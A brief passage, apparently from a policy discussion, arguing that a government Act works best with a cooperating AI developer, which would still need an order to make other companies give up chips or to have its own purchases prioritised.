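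The Act would therefore work best with a developer that wanted to cooperate. Such a developer might hurry without a government order, but it would need one to make another company give up chips or to have its own purchases filled before other customers'.
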